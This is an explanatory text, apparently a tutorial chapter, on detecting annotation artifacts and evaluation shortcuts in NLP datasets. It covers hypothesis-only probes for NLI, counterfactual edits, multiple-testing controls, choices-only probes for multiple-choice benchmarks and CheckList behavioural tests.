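The participants' worry about side effects was reasonable. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed the problem with a reward model, which scores a language model's responses. They added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to make each of these reviews begin with a consonant and change nothing else, but it also corrected the typing errors. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which makes it look as if the reward model scores reviews lower for beginning with a vowel.

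Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the text a second time, in this case so that it begins with a vowel again, and comparing the two rewrites. Both are free of typing errors and both scored −5.6, so the opening vowel made no difference. The method works only if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted changes in both directions.

Errudite's "#" could have a side effect too, because it leaves an odd symbol in the passage. One could check by using "#" to replace a name that BiDAF had not chosen. If BiDAF's answers changed about as often as when its chosen name was replaced, the symbol itself might be responsible.

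Language models can now design and run such edits. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that uses one model to look for unexpected behaviour in another and try 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause. Current models can respond differently to the same prompt, so CHIVE collects 30 responses per version and measures how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, the proposed explanation for a coding error was that the parameter names were misleading, which implies that renaming them should prevent the error.

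Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than on CHIVE's written explanations, many of which they expect to be incomplete or partly wrong. They also found that tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve predictions of an edit's effect over those made from the transcript alone, so there is still no good substitute for running the edit.

### Testing many explanations on one dataset

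Tools like Errudite make it easy to test too many explanations. If someone tries 20 unrelated false explanations and each has a 5% chance of looking true, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Adjusting a query until the examples it selects have a high error rate creates the same problem.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a procedure called JANUS to guard against this. The user lists yes/no properties of the examples before looking at the errors and splits the data in two. On one part, JANUS compares the error rates of examples with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes/no labels among the examples to see how large a difference can arise by chance. JANUS tests the properties with unusually large differences on the other part, where the difference must be in the same direction and at least 10 percentage points.

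Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions about linked tables. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 65% of the questions that required a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others. It confirmed none on 150 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, even though one candidate property was the number of distracting paragraphs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for running many tests, gave the same results at a comparable setting. It also produced fewer false alarms in simulations with no real patterns, so it seems the better choice.

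Distractors may still harm Haiku despite the MuSiQue result, because JANUS often misses real differences in samples of that size. In simulations, it confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time.

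## Running a hypothesis-only probe on a dataset

Reading a model's errors rarely uncovers annotation artifacts. Three papers published independently in 2018 described a more direct test: one by Gururangan and colleagues, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* by Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, and *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* by Tsuchiya.

Tsuchiya gives the example hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool". It is an entailment if the premise describes two boys swimming in the pool, a contradiction if it describes two women swimming there, and neutral if it describes two girls playing basketball. Nobody can choose between these labels without the premise. If a classifier that never sees a premise still does much better than guessing, the hypotheses contain clues to the labels.

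To run the probe on an NLI dataset:

1. Train a classifier on the training hypotheses alone, and compare its accuracy on the test hypotheses with the majority baseline.
2. If the probe does better, look for the words and sentence lengths that give away the labels.
3. Split the test set into easy examples, which the probe gets right, and hard examples, which it gets wrong.
4. Score full models, which see both sentences, on each part.

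### How workers wrote the SNLI hypotheses

SNLI's crowdworkers saw only the captions, not the photos. Bowman and colleagues gave them an example of each kind of sentence they had to write. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", the possible one was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and the false one was "The pets are sitting on a couch".

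Each example suggests a quick method. A worker can make a caption vaguer to get a true sentence, add a purpose to get a possible one, or say the subjects are sitting on a couch to get a false one. Workers wrote an average of about 230 sentences each, so they had good reason to reuse a method that worked.

Gururangan and colleagues give a set of three sentences that follows the same pattern. The caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed sentence mentions "at least three people" on the dock, the neutral one adds that she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family", and the contradictory one states that she is not taking money for the sticks. All three labels are correct, but someone who had seen a few hundred SNLI examples could probably guess them without the caption.

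Bowman and colleagues checked the quality of their data by having four more people label about a tenth of the pairs. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of those pairs. But these people saw both sentences, so they could only confirm that the labels were right and had no reason to notice that the hypothesis alone was often enough to predict the label.

### Scores on SNLI and MultiNLI

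The majority baseline is 34.3%, since 3,368 of the 9,824 test pairs with a majority label are entailments. The workers wrote equal numbers of sentences for each label, but the baseline is above 33.3% because the checkers changed some labels and 176 of the original 10,000 pairs ended up without a majority label.

Gururangan and colleagues reached their 67.0% with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Tsuchiya reached 63.3% with Naive Bayes, an even simpler method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and ignores word order. Poliak and colleagues reached 69.0% with a neural network that processes the words in order. Naive Bayes achieved more than four fifths of the neural network's gain over the baseline, which suggests that most of the clues are single words.

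Gururangan and colleagues also probed MultiNLI, a later dataset whose makers used much the same writing task but took the premises from sources such as fiction, letters and telephone conversations. FastText reached 53.9% on test examples from the same genres as the training data, against a baseline of 35.4%, and 52.3% on those from other genres, against a baseline of 35.2%. Poliak and colleagues suggest that the variety of genres reduced the clues, but fastText's scores show that some remained.

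Researchers had already found similar problems in other tasks by leaving out part of the input. In one task, a system reads a four-sentence story and chooses between a sensible and a senseless ending, so random guessing is 50% accurate. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) reached 72.4% accuracy using only the style of the endings. In *Pay Attention to the Ending*, Cai et al. (2017) reached 72.5% without the story and only 74.7% with it.

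Questions about images had the same weakness. In *VQA* (2015), models that saw only the question scored 48% to 50%, while the best model that also saw the image scored 58%. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) found that answering "yes" to every question in that dataset beginning "Do you see a" scored 87% on those questions. People had written the questions while looking at the images, and they seldom asked about things that weren't there.

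### Ten datasets compared

Poliak and colleagues ran their probe on ten datasets, which they grouped by how the examples were made. In elicited datasets, people wrote a hypothesis for a given premise and label. In judged datasets, software paired the sentences and people labeled the pairs. Recast datasets were converted from data for other language tasks, with little human work.

| Dataset | Type | Examples | Majority baseline | Probe |
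|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | Elicited | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Add-one RTE | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SPR | Recast | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| FN+ | Recast | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% |
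| DPR | Recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

(The MultiNLI scores are for development data from the training genres, because the test labels are not public.)

The probe beat the majority baseline on six datasets, with the largest relative gains on the two elicited ones. It matched the baseline exactly on the other four. Those four are also the smallest datasets, with at most 10,000 examples each, so the probe may have had too little data to learn any clues they contain.

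For example, Tsuchiya's probe also failed to beat the baseline on SICK, where it predicted "neutral" for 4,919 of the 4,927 test examples. He suggests that SICK lacks SNLI's clues because its makers derived the sentences with rules instead of asking people to write them. But his probe had only 4,500 training examples, and Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which negation was highly predictive of SICK's labels. Training the SNLI probe on only 4,500 examples would help show how much of the difference is due to training set size.

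The gains also have different causes. FN+ tests whether a sentence keeps its meaning when a word is replaced, and some of the replacements produced nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues read 100 hypotheses that the probe had labelled correctly, 50 as entailed and 50 as not entailed. Of the entailed hypotheses, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those not entailed, so the probe could often predict the label from grammar alone.

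SPR includes hypotheses about whether someone or something in a sentence was sentient. The probe correctly accepted this hypothesis for "experts" and rejected it for "the campaign". It had learned something true about the world, which is hardly a flaw in the dataset, but such examples don't test whether a model can use the premise.

### Finding the words and lengths that give away the label

Once a probe has beaten the baseline, the next step is to find out how. Poliak and colleagues calculated, for each word, the share of its occurrences that go with a given label:

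p(label | word) = count(word, label) ÷ count(word).

Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) ÷ (p(word) × p(label))].

A PMI of 0 means that the word and the label are unrelated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word occurs in 3% of contradictions, 0.1% of entailments and 0.1% of neutral hypotheses, and that the three labels are equally common. Then

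p(contradiction | word) = 3 ÷ (3 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.94,

and, using natural logarithms,

PMI = ln(0.94 ÷ ⅓) ≈ 1.03.

The highest possible value is ln 3, or about 1.10, for a word that occurs only in contradictions.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, point out that the two measures rank words identically when the labels are equally common. Both measures also give the highest possible score to any word that occurs only once in the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues reduced this problem by adding 100 to every count. If each label has 180,000 hypotheses, the invented word occurs 5,400 times in contradictions and 180 times with each of the other labels, and the extra counts lower its PMI only from 1.03 to 1.00. The PMI of a word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, drops from 1.10 to 0.02. Poliak and colleagues instead ignored words that occurred fewer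 than five times and sorted the strongest remaining ones by frequency.

Gardner and colleagues prefer a significance test, which takes account of frequency without an arbitrary cut-off. For a word that occurs n times in a dataset with three equally common labels,

z = (p(label | word) − ⅓) ÷ √(⅓ × ⅔ ÷ n).

They tested about 28,000 words in SNLI, so they set a strict threshold, a z of about 5. The word that occurs three times has a z of only 2.4. A word that occurs 50,000 times and goes with the neutral label in 36% of cases has a z of 12.6, even though its PMI is just 0.08. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest z for the neutral label. A list sorted by PMI would miss them, though one would expect these words from workers who kept adding purposes.

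The words with high PMI also match the recipes. In SNLI, those for entailment are general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", and Gururangan and colleagues think the example with the dogs probably encouraged this. Those for neutral hypotheses add details that a caption seldom settles, such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite". Those for contradiction include "nobody" and "no", "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a caption, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

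No single word explains the probe's score, since even the most predictive words are fairly rare. Phrases also help predict the label. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that 85.2% of hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions.

Sentence length is easier to check. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens, whereas 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with at most 5 are entailments. Entailed hypotheses are probably shorter because workers shortened the caption to get a true sentence. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

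### Splitting the test set into easy and hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues put the examples that fastText got right in an easy set and the rest in a hard set. They then trained three of the best models of the time as usual, with both sentences, and scored them on each set to see how well they performed where the clues don't help.

| Model | Full SNLI test set | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
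| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

The full score is the average of the other two, weighted by the size of each set. For DIIN, this gives

0.67 × 93.4 + 0.33 × 72.7 ≈ 86.6,

which matches the reported 86.5 apart from rounding. The hard set contains a third of the examples but accounts for two thirds of DIIN's errors. On MultiNLI's familiar genres, DIIN scored 87.6% on the easy examples and 64.1% on the hard ones.

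A gap like this suggests that a model relies on the clues, but hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons, so Tsuchiya added a more direct check. He trained two neural networks on complete SNLI examples, then tested them with every premise word replaced by a placeholder for an unknown word. With the premises intact, one network scored 87.8% on his easy set and 57.8% on his hard set. Without them, it still scored 66.0% on the easy set but only 33.7% on the hard set, which is about the level of guessing. It had evidently learned to use the clues in the hypotheses.

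Newer models narrowed the gap between the easy and hard sets. Liu and colleagues ran BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) on the hard set that Gururangan and colleagues had used. BERT scored 80.3% on the hard set and 90.5% on the full test set, and RoBERTa scored 82.7% and 91.7%. RoBERTa must therefore have scored about 96% on the easy set, a gap of around 13 points, compared with 21 for DIIN.

The result also depends on how one defines "hard". A probe's hard set includes examples with no strong clue, on which the probe guessed wrong. Liu and colleagues built a stricter set by collecting word patterns that go with one label more than 80% of the time, then keeping only examples in which every such pattern goes with a wrong label. In one example, the premise describes a bare-chested man squeezing his head and arm into a toilet seat, and the hypothesis describes a gentleman "with no chest hair" who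 wrangles "his way" through the seat. "No" usually goes with contradiction and "his way" with neutral, but the correct label is entailment. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on this set and 98.9% on examples whose patterns all go with the right label.

Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting the easy examples from the training data can create new artifacts. If all the contradictions containing "no" are removed, the word remains only in entailed and neutral hypotheses, and a model can learn that link instead. The easy examples also contain information a model should learn, such as that a dog is an animal.

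A milder approach is to keep the easy examples but give them less weight in training, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026). Removing the weighting lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points, but the ordinary test set is a poor measure of the benefit because it contains the same clues.

### Changing the writing task

If the writing task produces the clues, changing the task should change them. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues tested this with a small group of professional annotators in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020). In one version, the annotators wrote hypotheses from scratch, as for MultiNLI. In another, they edited a copy of the premise. Editing largely removed the link between negation and contradiction without introducing a strong new one, and both versions took about the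 same time. However, the study's main aim was to produce better data for training models before they learn other language tasks, and the edited data were no better for this.

The examples in the instructions also affect what annotators write. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) asked graduate students to write questions about how long events last. When the instructions included examples, 68% of the questions used the phrase "how long", compared with 38% without them. With only ten participants, these figures are rough. But Parmar and colleagues also looked at 14 published datasets, mostly for question answering, and found that the most common pattern in the instructions' examples appeared in about 60% of the collected data on average.

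Replacing the crowdworkers with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B nearly the same instructions as the SNLI workers. A BERT model that saw only the hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the models' sentences, compared with 72% on a similar amount of SNLI. The language models had their own patterns. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. Llama 2 used "Someone", a word that also appears in the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis, 4,092 times, always in neutral hypotheses. All three models date from 2023, and newer ones may vary their sentences more. Anyone who uses them to write a dataset can check by running the same probe, as *SEA-NLI* (2026), a benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, did.

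## What a partial-input score does and does not show

Gururangan and colleagues concluded from their easy and hard sets that NLI models depend heavily on annotation artifacts. A probe's score alone can't establish this, because a model given both sentences has better evidence and may not need the artifacts.

### Testing whether a full model uses the clues

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the model to a person learning a task from examples that contain clues. If someone hides the context, the person has to rely on the clues, but with everything in view the person may still learn to do the task properly. They tested RoBERTa in five steps:

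1. They fine-tuned one copy on SNLI's hypotheses alone and another on the full pairs. The two copies scored 70% and 91% on the test set.
2. They selected test examples that either the hypothesis-only copy or a simple word-based classifier got right, since these were the likeliest to contain clues.
3. One author rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct, and left the hypothesis as it was.
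4. The other author labelled the new pairs without seeing the old or the intended label (κ = 0.78).
5. They ran the full model on 300 edited pairs, 50 for each of the six possible changes of label.

One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl is walking an ox in a green field, so the hypothesis is a contradiction. In the edited premise, the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed. A model that ignores the premise gives the same answer both times, so if it gets the original right, it gets the edited version wrong.

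| Original label | Correct when the new label is entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

RoBERTa averaged 73%, so it usually followed the premise even when the hypothesis suggested a different label. The word-based classifier was also given both sentences but got only 16% right. Its low score is partly by design, because the original examples were chosen in part because it had labeled them correctly.

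One of Tsuchiya's networks had labelled most easy examples correctly with the premises blanked out. The two results are compatible, because a model can rely on other clues when the premise is missing and still use the premise when it is there.

The clues probably still influenced the model, because 73% is well below the 91% on ordinary test examples. The model did worst when a neutral hypothesis became an entailed one. Neutral hypotheses often add details to the caption, and RoBERTa may have kept treating those details as unsupported after the new premise supplied them. These pairs may also just be harder, because an entailing premise has to establish every detail. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", meaning that a high score is a reason to test the full model but does not determine what the test will find.

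The result of such a test can depend on the model's training. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied a benchmark in which a model reads the record of an AI agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. The benchmark's makers had inserted the errors, and in 310 of 311 runs by one agent, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step. Picking the last step with written reasoning was therefore right in 99.7% of those runs.

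Xu and Gao had a language model write plausible reasoning for the later steps, which moved the clue and left the error where it was. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which they had not trained on the benchmark, started at 59% and 57% and lost 4.2 and 9.0 points. Small models they had fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels started at 99.7% or higher and lost between 31 and 99 points. The fine-tuned models had learned to depend on the clue, while the others hardly used it. In 2018, researchers fine-tuned a model on the dataset they tested it on, whereas people now often just give a general-purpose model instructions, so findings from that time may not apply well to current models.

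### Clues that a partial-input probe misses

A low partial-input score does not prove that a dataset is free of artifacts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with two altered versions of SNLI.

For the first, they made three copies of each example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. Every hypothesis then occurs once with each label, so a hypothesis-only probe can do no better than chance. A model that is also given the premise can read the label directly from it.

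A premise-only probe would catch that trick, so the second version defeats both probes. Feng and colleagues added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and the combination determined the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
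| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every code word goes with each label exactly once. If a dataset contains only these nine combinations, a probe given only one code word is right a third of the time, while a model given both can memorise the table and score 100%.

Feng and colleagues found a weaker pattern of this kind in SNLI, a real dataset. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when they added the last noun of the premise. This 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only version got wrong. In one of those examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera". With the noun added, the classifier correctly switched from entailment to contradiction. The most similar training examples included children smiling at cameras.

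They count this as an artifact because a single noun looks useless to a person, but that is debatable. In their other example, the noun is "train", the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys, and the label is entailment. A person could make a sensible guess from that noun, so some of the 4.5 points may come from real evidence in the premise.

Feng and colleagues also mention SWAG, a multiple-choice benchmark whose makers picked wrong answers that fooled a group of classifiers, some of which saw only part of the input. BERT easily solved it with the full input.

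### Why hard examples may be hard for any model

DIIN scored 20.7 points lower on SNLI's hard set than on its easy set, but clues may not explain the whole gap. The hard set contains the examples that one classifier got wrong, and it may have more odd wording or disputed labels than the easy set. If so, even a model that had never learned the clues could do worse on it.

Wrong labels don't seem to be the reason here. In *Grounded Textual Entailment*, Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018) checked 527 SNLI test pairs, including 176 from the hard set. They judged 16% of all contradiction labels to be wrong, compared with 10% of those in the hard set. The rates for the other two labels were also slightly lower in the hard set. The sample is small, and a correctly labeled example can still be difficult.

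Selection is easier to see with AFLite, a filtering method that Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) tested in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. It trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the examples, deletes the examples they predict most reliably, and repeats this on the rest. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied AFLite with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Annotators agreed less on the NLI examples that survived, and agreement was even lower when the filtering used stronger models. Because AFLite uses representations of both sentences, it deletes easy examples of every kind, so its selection effect is probably larger than a hypothesis-only probe's.

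One control is to measure how much worse people do on the hard examples. Le Bras and colleagues estimated this from the five existing labels on each SNLI validation pair. After filtering, human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%, a loss of 10.3 points. RoBERTa fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, but it also had far fewer training examples. Trained on a random, unfiltered set of the same size, it scored 88.3%, so the filtering itself lowered its score by about 25.7 points. If examples that are harder for people are equally harder for models, the added difficulty accounts for about 10 of those points and leaves about 15 for other causes, such as lost clues.

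Even that remainder may be too high, because the filtering used RoBERTa's own representations. Phang and colleagues found that nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking when they used that model to filter the test set. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered with the older model ESIM instead, RoBERTa's score fell by 13.7 points and the human score by 5.8.

The same control would work for the hard set of Gururangan and colleagues. Someone could measure how much more often individual annotators disagree with the majority label in the hard set than in the easy set, and compare that difference with the model's accuracy gap between the two sets. A second control would be to test a similar model fine-tuned on NLI data with different clues. If it also did worse on SNLI's hard set than on its easy set, SNLI's clues could not be the whole explanation.

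*QuALITY* (2021), a benchmark of questions about long texts, shows how much human accuracy can differ between hard and easy questions in carefully checked data. Its hard half contains the questions that most people got wrong under time pressure. The majority vote of new annotators was correct on 89.1% of a sample of hard questions and 97.0% of the easy ones.

### What happens when the easy examples go

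Gururangan and colleagues warned that keeping only the hard examples can create new artifacts. For example, removing the easy contradictions makes the word "no" a sign of the other two labels, entailment and neutral.

AFLite partly deals with this by working in rounds, because each round trains new classifiers that can detect clues created by the last deletion. RoBERTa scored 62.6% on the examples left after several rounds, compared with 72.1% when Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number in a single pass. Clues still survived, as a hypothesis-only RoBERTa scored 48.5% on the filtered data, down from 72.0%, although only about a sixth of the training examples were left.

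Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the clues across the labels instead. This would mean adding entailed and neutral hypotheses that contain "no" until the word no longer helps predict the label.

Researchers still use filtering. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed questions that two of three models answered correctly without the accompanying text, wherever a benchmark had enough questions to spare. Such a rule also removes some good questions by chance. If three models guess independently among four options, at least two will be right on about 16% of questions that contain no clue.

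### Hypotheses written by language models

A hypothesis-only probe does even better on hypotheses written by language models than on those written by crowdworkers, reaching 96% on GPT-4's. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, also tested each probe on hypotheses from the other sources. The probe trained on crowdworkers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than its score on crowdworkers' hypotheses. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contained many of the same patterns as the crowdworkers', and more consistently. For a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4's entailed hypothesis was "People are outdoors" and its contradiction was "Two women are swimming in a pool".

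Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300 pairs, and with 92.7% of SNLI's, so checking the labels alone would have given no reason to prefer the human data. A partial-input score of 96% doesn't prove that a model fine-tuned on GPT-4's pairs would ignore the premises. But Xu and Gao's experiment with fine-tuned models suggests that the risk is serious when clues reveal nearly every answer, because a model then gains little in training from learning anything else.

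### Answering multiple-choice questions without the question

In multiple choice, the equivalent probe gives a model the answer options but not the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone and tested it on held-out questions.

The benchmarks have different numbers of options, so the raw scores are hard to compare. If the probe can identify the answer to some share of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, that share is

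(accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance).

| Benchmark | Subject | Chance | Probe | Share identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | Everyday situations, corrected subset of HellaSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | Everyday situations | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Common misconceptions | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% | 34% |
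| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 39% | 19% |

MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder than MMLU, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of its extra wrong options. Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make the right answer easier to spot.

GoldenSwag shows that neither filtering a benchmark nor a low partial-input score guarantees that shortcuts are gone. It was selected from HellaSwag partly to reduce such shortcuts, and without the questions, models that were only prompted did score lower on it than on HellaSwag. But the fine-tuned probe scored higher. The type of probe also mattered on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-4B, given only the answer options, scored 23% when prompted and 41% after fine-tuning. A developer who tries only prompting may therefore miss most of the clues.

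As with NLI, these scores don't show that a model uses the clues when it also sees the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with 820 questions from six commonsense datasets. The questions came in pairs with the same two options but different right answers, so a model that ignored the question could do no better than chance. Twelve models ranked in almost the same order on these questions as on the original data (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the prompt). No model's rank therefore seems to depend mainly on the clues, though all twelve could still gain a similar number of points from them without changing the order.

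### When a model works out the missing question

A model can also do well without the question by using knowledge that the question is supposed to test. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Someone might pick the can because it is the only drink container, or might guess that the question is probably about recycling and pick the can because it is recyclable.

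Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, looked for this difference in the reasoning that models write before answering. They gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks. All the models beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. One author then read 180 pieces of reasoning from three models, covering both right and wrong answers, and sorted the strategies into five groups:

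- recalling facts about the options
- ruling out options that are false in themselves
- noticing what several options have in common
- guessing the missing question
- using a superficial cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

A second author labelled 20 of the pieces independently, with 93% agreement. Superficial cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. When a model had guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of cases where the answer was right and 9% of cases where it was wrong. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%.

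Written reasoning may not describe how a model reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues ran three checks. The models mostly gave the same answer whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-5 correctly identified a model's chosen option from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. When the researchers planted cues such as duplicate options, the reasoning mentioned them. These checks make the reasoning useful evidence, though it could pass all three and still omit something that influenced the answer.

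A bigger doubt is that a model may have memorized the question from its training data. None of the guessed questions matched the original word for word, but a model can memorize the gist. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, found 45% of a sample of MMLU questions online, so memorization could explain some of the successful guesses.

Their tool, also called BenchMarker, tests for this distinction automatically. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 see only the options, choose an answer and guess the question. The tool reports a shortcut only if the majority answer is right and a judge model finds that the guessed question differs from the real one. On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of the questions correctly from the options alone, but the tool reported shortcuts in only 6%. The best judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of cases (κ = 0.61), so the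 shortcut rates are approximate. Removing the questions with shortcuts from all 12 benchmarks in the study did not change the ranking of ten models.

This doesn't refute the results of Chandak and colleagues. Their probe was a small model that had learned from thousands of sets of options which ones tend to be right, and it probably relied much more on statistical patterns than on guessing the question. Their main complaint also applies to legitimate inference, because options help a model find an answer it might not have produced by itself, and a user who asks an ordinary question provides none. They therefore recommend withholding the options and having a second model compare the answer with the recorded one.

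Developers who keep multiple choice can use a model's written reasoning to see how to fix a question. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, and the model then wrongly chose the bottle.

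## Writing behavioural tests for one skill at a time

Before 2020, researchers usually tested a model for one skill with a challenge set, a collection of test examples about one or a few phenomena. Most challenge sets were for NLI, and some were based on models' errors. For *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues read 100 errors by one of the best MultiNLI models of the time. In 29%, the model seemed to have relied on how many words the two sentences shared. In another 13%, a word such as "no" or "not" had led it to answer "contradiction". They then built "stress tests" for these two problems and four others.

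For the negation test, they added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development data. The added clause is always true, so for any hypothesis h,

h and TRUE = h,

and the label stays the same. The model's accuracy on familiar genres fell from 74.2% to 39.5%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

The model probably leaned towards "neutral" whenever a hypothesis contained words missing from the premise. On the negation test, Naik and colleagues found that models wrongly answered "neutral" more often. They found no increase in wrong "contradiction" answers, which would be expected if "not" had misled the models. Another of their stress tests added "and true is true", which contains no negation, and accuracy still fell 27 points, to 47.2%, compared with a fall of 35 points on the negation test. Someone who had run only the negation test would have blamed negation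 for the whole 35-point drop.

### The steps of CheckList

A challenge set usually covers one task, and it gives little guidance on what else to test. Ribeiro and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for any language task, called CheckList. It has six steps:

1. List the skills that the task requires.
2. Draw a table with a row for each skill and a column for each of three types of test.
3. For each cell where a test makes sense, write a template or an edit that produces test inputs.
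4. Fill the blanks in the templates from word lists.
5. Set a rule for what counts as a failure.
6. Run the model and calculate its failure rate on each test.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that testers start with ten skills and add others specific to their task. The ten are vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typing errors, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (whom "he" or "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logical consistency.

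| Type of test | What the tester provides | The model passes if | Example for sentiment analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Simple inputs with labels | It gives the right label | "The food is not poor" is positive or neutral |
| Invariance | Existing texts and an edit that should not matter | Its answer stays the same | Change "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline |
| Directional expectation | Existing texts and an edit with a known effect | Its answer does not move the wrong way | Add "You are lame." to a tweet, which should not make it more positive |

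The tester has to know the right answers to write a minimum functionality test. The other two types only compare the model's answers before and after an edit to the input, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run them on unlabelled tweets.

### From a template to a failure rate

One of their templates for negation is `I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.` The paper lists some of the words for each blank:

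- `{NEGATION}`: didn't, can't say I
- `{POS_VERB}`: love, like
- `{THING}`: food, flight, service

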